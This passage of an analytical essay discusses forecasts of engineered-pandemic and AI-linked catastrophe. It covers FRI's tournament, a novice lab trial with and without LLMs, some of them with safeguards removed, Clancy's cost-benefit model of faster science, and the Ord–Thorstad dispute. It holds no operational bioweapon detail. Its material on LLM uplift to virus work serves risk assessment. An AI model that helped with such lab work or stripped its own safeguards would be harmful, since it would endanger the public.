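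The results are even less informative about accuracy on biology. The resolved questions included some on biological weapons, but FRI's summary reports no separate accuracy score for them. The two groups' scores would probably be similar, because scoring rules give nearly the same score to different low forecasts of an event that doesn't happen. Williams expected two other biological questions to resolve in 2024, on deaths from malaria and on mRNA vaccines for diseases other than coronaviruses. These test knowledge of public health and vaccine development, which helps in judging defences against a pandemic but not how likely someone is to start one.

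The questions that resolve in 2030 may not show which group is more accurate either. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

A more informative test came from an experiment on how hard the laboratory work is, one of the points that had divided the tournament's teams. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models dated from summer 2025, and some had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three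 of the main tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

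The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The actual rates correspond to about five successes in one group of novices and four in the other, so the trial found no significant effect of LLMs but could not rule out a modest one.

The virologists' main error was expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected LLMs to raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters expected LLMs to double it. The superforecasters therefore overestimated the proportional benefit of AI by more, but they were more accurate overall because their estimate for novices without AI was much more realistic.

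The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain. For the novices with LLMs, a comparison of the virologists with everyone else gave a p-value of 0.065. If the groups did not really differ, a difference at least this large would arise about 6.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. Comparisons of superforecasters with all the experts were further from significance, at 0.239 for the novices with LLMs and 0.727 for those without. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. This is mild evidence, from a single trial, that superforecasters are better at predicting such trials.

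FRI also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Three months later, FRI told the forecasters how the trial had turned out, showed them each other's forecasts and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed notably.

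The tournament's participants had also seen each other's forecasts and months of argument, yet the two groups did not converge, so the trial result plausibly caused much of the change here. People can accept evidence from an experiment, unlike an opponent's argument, without conceding that the other side has better judgement. Most of these forecasters had also just seen their own predictions fail, a kind of feedback that the tournament's long-range questions could not provide.

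The range may also have narrowed because some people moved towards the middle after seeing everyone else's forecasts, or because the 12 who did not reply held unusual views. FRI could separate these effects in a future study by showing some forecasters only the result and others only the forecasts. The question also concerned a single year in the near future, and people may be more willing to change their minds about that than about the rest of the century.

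The forecasters did expect further results of this kind to change their estimates. FRI asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, by contrast, participants expected the answer to even their best short-run question to resolve almost none of their disagreement.

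Trials like this can help settle how many people are able to make a dangerous pathogen. But the superforecasters and the biorisk experts differed most on whether a pandemic that had already killed 10% of humanity would go on to kill almost everyone else, and these trials can't test that.

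## How the forecasts have been used, and the newer estimates of AI-linked risk

Anyone who wants to base a decision on the tournament has to choose between the two groups' forecasts or combine them. Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, faced this choice in his study of whether faster science is worth its dangers. He considered grants that make scientific institutions more effective. Such grants should make people richer and healthier, but they may also bring forward the time when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy calls the period after they gain this ability the "time of perils". He treats the tournament's forecasts as the best evidence of how dangerous that period would be, and thinks anyone who prefers other numbers should justify them.

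### Yearly risks and the break-even level

The tournament asked for cumulative probabilities, but Clancy needed annual ones. On the 1% question for engineered pathogens, the biorisk experts' median was 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050. The difference is 6.78 percentage points over 20 years, or about 0.34% a year.

Clancy's own calculation is slightly more exact. On the experts' figures, the world has a 98.78% chance of avoiding such a pandemic until 2030 and a 92% chance of avoiding one until 2050. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 93.1% chance of avoiding one for the 20 years after 2030, if none has happened by then. The twentieth root of 93.1% is 99.65%, which leaves a risk of 0.35% a year. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

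| Yearly risk of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biorisk experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

Clancy simplifies this pattern in his model to a single jump in risk around 2037. To estimate deaths, he assumes that a pandemic killing 1% to 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a worse one that falls short of extinction kills 20%. Under these assumptions, a person's yearly chance of dying from an engineered pathogen rises by 0.0021 percentage points on the superforecasters' forecasts and by 0.0385 percentage points on the experts'. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.1% of humanity in 2021, so the increase is equivalent to an extra year like 2021 every 48 years on the superforecasters' forecasts and every two and a half years on the experts'.

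To explain when this risk would outweigh the benefits of science, Clancy imagines a parent who can give up a year of scientific progress to delay the time of perils by a year. Let *d* be the yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic during the time of perils. The delay spares the child one dangerous year. If the child had died that year, the grandchild would never have been born, so the delay saves 2*d* lifetimes on average. The lost science would have helped only the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to spread. It would have raised the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life, or 0.386% in total. The risk therefore outweighs the benefits when 2*d* is more than 0.386%, which means *d* is more than about 0.19%.

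In Clancy's full models, which include later generations, the break-even level is 0.13% to 0.15%. The experts' 0.0385% is less than a third of that. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation, the benefits of faster science would outweigh its dangers whichever group is right, although the dangers the experts forecast would cancel nearly 30% of the benefit.

### Why extinction changes the answer

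The break-even level leaves out the value of the distant future, which extinction would destroy. Clancy therefore asks how much that future would have to be worth for a one-year pause in science to be the better choice. He measures this value in years of the present world's total welfare.

In his more realistic model of health, a year of science is worth about 3% of one such year. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 during the time of perils. At that risk, a pause is better only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years (3% of 625,000). The experts' forecasts imply a risk of 1 in 4,375, which lowers the threshold to 95 years. In his simpler model, the thresholds are about 91,000 and 472 years.

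Many people would value humanity's future at more than 95 years of present welfare, so they should prefer the pause if they accept the experts' forecasts. Most would prefer faster science if they accept the superforecasters' forecasts instead. But Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make the expected future so valuable that the superforecasters' tiny risk would matter too.

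Clancy describes the experts as a group of 14 who had argued at length with the superforecasters, but only seven gave the final extinction forecasts he uses, and they had not debated that question. The small sample may not matter much, because the median for all 14 in the first survey was nearly the same. The choice of survey for the superforecasters affects the result more. Their median was ten times higher in the first survey, and using it would cut the 19,000-year threshold to about 1,900.

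### Clancy's reasons for trusting the superforecasters

Clancy puts the odds that the superforecasters are right at about 3 in 4. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower forecasts of extinction from all causes. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%, compared with 1.1% and 32% among experts. Clancy infers that people who understood the opposing arguments were less worried. But the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone with a typical view could predict the group's median well without understanding anyone's arguments, while someone who thought extinction 30% likely would tend to guess too high.

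Clancy also sees signs of a general bias towards pessimism. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact or supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Since AI has little to do with such events, he suspects that pessimists are more likely to study catastrophes. He adds that overoptimistic superforecasters would have learned from their mistakes.

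The point about pessimists fits how FRI recruited its experts, but the point about superforecasters is weaker. Superforecasters got their feedback from short-run questions, on which someone who always underestimates rare disasters will usually score well. General pessimism also can't explain why the biorisk experts worried about engineered pathogens in particular.

Clancy's remaining evidence is about track records. In a study of development programmes, superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges for the results, though no better at single estimates. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23. Apparently one attack occurred. This favours the lower estimates only slightly, because if attacks happen independently and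 2.75 was the right number to expect, one or none would still occur about a quarter of the time.

Even someone who accepts the 3 in 4 odds still has to give the experts' extinction risk a weight of one quarter. The weighted average is about 1 in 17,000 a year, some 36 times the superforecasters' figure, which lowers the threshold for preferring a pause from 19,000 years to roughly 500.

Clancy instead narrows the cases in which a pause would help. He gives a 50% chance that the discoveries needed for the time of perils already exist, so that slowing science can't delay it, and another 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger, for example by producing defences sooner. Combined with the one-in-four chance that the experts are right, this leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He acknowledges that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh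 the gains in the rest, but he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He recommends funding faster science and protection against biological risks as separate goals.

### The dispute over Toby Ord's 1 in 30

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The table compares his estimates with the tournament's medians for extinction.

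| | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics | Engineered divided by natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.01% | 3.3% | about 330 |
| Biorisk experts, extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | about 6 |

Defenders of Ord can cite the biorisk experts, whose estimate was within a factor of about three of his, while critics can cite the superforecasters, whose estimate was some 330 times lower than his. The experts' agreement with Ord is weaker evidence for his estimate if they came from the same intellectual circles as he did, which FRI's recruitment makes likely.

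Ord's broader definition explains little of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. A pandemic that permanently ended civilisation would almost certainly kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance of an engineered pandemic killing that many people. The biorisk experts gave 3%, which is about as high as Ord's estimate for permanent ruin.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord never justifies such a high number. He doesn't draw on the tournament, but finds that Ord's own evidence shows only that biological accidents and attacks are possible, not that they could end civilisation. For instance, Ord discusses experiments that make viruses more transmissible, but a thousand-page risk assessment of such research for the US government modelled at most 80 million deaths. That is about 1% of humanity, the tournament's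 lowest threshold.

Ord describes a Soviet bioweapons programme with 9,000 scientists and large stockpiles of smallpox and plague. Thorstad replies that, according to a leading specialist, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might try to deter attacks by building a pathogen that threatens everyone. Thorstad answers that nuclear weapons already serve as a deterrent and can be better targeted. Ord also fears that biotechnology will spread to groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas and tried to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and says that even if it did, Ord needs to show that such a group could do it.

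One reader objected that Thorstad judges future technology by present evidence. Amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, the reader argued, and nobody could have empirical proof of that yet. The reader also criticised Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of the covid-19 pandemic would not produce one existential catastrophe, arguing that the relevant comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some much deadlier.

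These replies show that the absence of past disasters can't settle how high the risk is, but they don't give a reason to put it at 1 in 30. The disagreement is largely about what probability to start from. Thorstad thinks most imaginable catastrophes have probabilities far below one in a million, so he wants very strong evidence for a claim of 1 in 30. Someone who thinks new technology makes the past a poor guide will start with a higher probability and ask for less evidence. Thorstad also complains that effective altruists rarely tell him exactly what the threat is. They may hold back for fear of information hazards, but outsiders then can't check whether the high estimates are well founded.

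### Forecasts of epidemics involving language models

Newer studies mostly cover smaller disasters in the next few years and how AI might contribute to them. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so this group was much closer to the technical work than the tournament's 14 experts.

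The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3%. FRI then asked how this would change in 13 scenarios in which LLMs had particular abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if an LLM matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. For the influenza scenario, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

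Most respondents expected LLMs to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that, according to the study, recent advances could mean human-caused pandemics were five times as likely as a year earlier.

That goes further than the forecasts. The experts had estimated the risk in 2028 under a hypothetical condition, and FRI had not asked them again after it was met. LLMs had already passed the virology threshold when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about the novice laboratory trial, yet the median probability given for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still only 0.3%. The respondents were different, but their question was slightly broader, which should have raised the figure.

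The earlier experts may have treated success on the test as a sign of much broader progress. Someone who expects a result after 2030 but is asked to imagine it happening by early 2026 will probably imagine AI that is better at many other things too. LLMs then passed the test but did not help novices do much better in the laboratory.

FRI now thinks superforecasters and domain experts broadly agree about biological risk from AI. The 2025 study gives some support for this, since FRI describes the generalist forecasters' results as similar to the experts'. Parry and colleagues also looked at the ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts who had best predicted the laboratory trial and related questions. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% for all participants, and it fell to 0.10% after they learned the results.

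*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides similar evidence, but covers only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try without being stopped, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people it would kill. He puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% for the present risk and 0.6% for the risk with such AI. But they disagreed considerably about the present risk, with a 90% range of 0.01% to 1%.

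All these forecasts concern much smaller events than the ones the tournament's participants disagreed about. Experts have given similar probabilities to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and one that kills 80 million, 800 times as many. The 2025 experts gave 0.3% for the smaller event in 2028. The tournament experts' forecasts implied 0.18% a year for the larger one up to 2030, and 0.35% a year after that. Someone who held both views about 2028 would have to believe that about 60% of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 80 million. With the superforecasters' 0.04% a year in place of the tournament experts' figure, that share would be about one in eight.

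Even one in eight looks high compared with Righetti's estimates. He expects an epidemic started by a lone attacker to kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. He excludes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which might be worse.

The 2025 experts may be less worried about the worst pandemics than the tournament's experts were. People may also assign roughly the same small probability to any unprecedented biological disaster, whatever its size. FRI could find out by asking the same people about both death tolls. Until someone does, the agreement about epidemics that kill 100,000 people is weak evidence about whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about extinction.

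### Forecasts from 2026

FRI has since asked again about the broader risk of global catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. It surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June 2026, and in September it began publishing forecasts made by AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports both sets of results. The automated figures are medians of four models' forecasts: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The table compares them with the tournament's forecasts. The tournament totals for all causes are from FRI's full tournament report, as given by Clancy.

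| Forecasters | Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9.04% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 12% | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% |

The 2026 experts' estimates of total risk are close to those of the tournament's superforecasters, and the AI models' estimates are close to those of the tournament's experts on both questions. The 2026 experts gave lower estimates than the tournament's experts, probably largely because different people were recruited.

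The AI models' forecasts were close to those of the tournament's experts, but this is weak evidence that the experts were right. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it may well find the tournament's results or articles based on them. One model had matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark by July 2026, but accuracy on questions that have already resolved may not carry over to forecasts for 2100, for either models or human superforecasters. The four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

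These totals put only a loose limit on the risk from engineered pandemics. The expert panel's forecast for all causes by 2100 is about five percentage points higher than its forecast for AI, and that difference also has to cover nuclear war and natural pandemics. As in the tournament, the AI figure may include some of the biological risk. However, FRI now requires AI to be the proximate cause, which may exclude a pathogen made by someone who got advice from a chatbot.

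FRI's automated forecasts, which it updates weekly, also cover human-caused epidemics. An epidemic meets the threshold if it causes 100,000 deaths, an equivalent amount of illness, or $220 billion in economic damage. This threshold is easier to reach than the one in the 2025 study, which counted only deaths.
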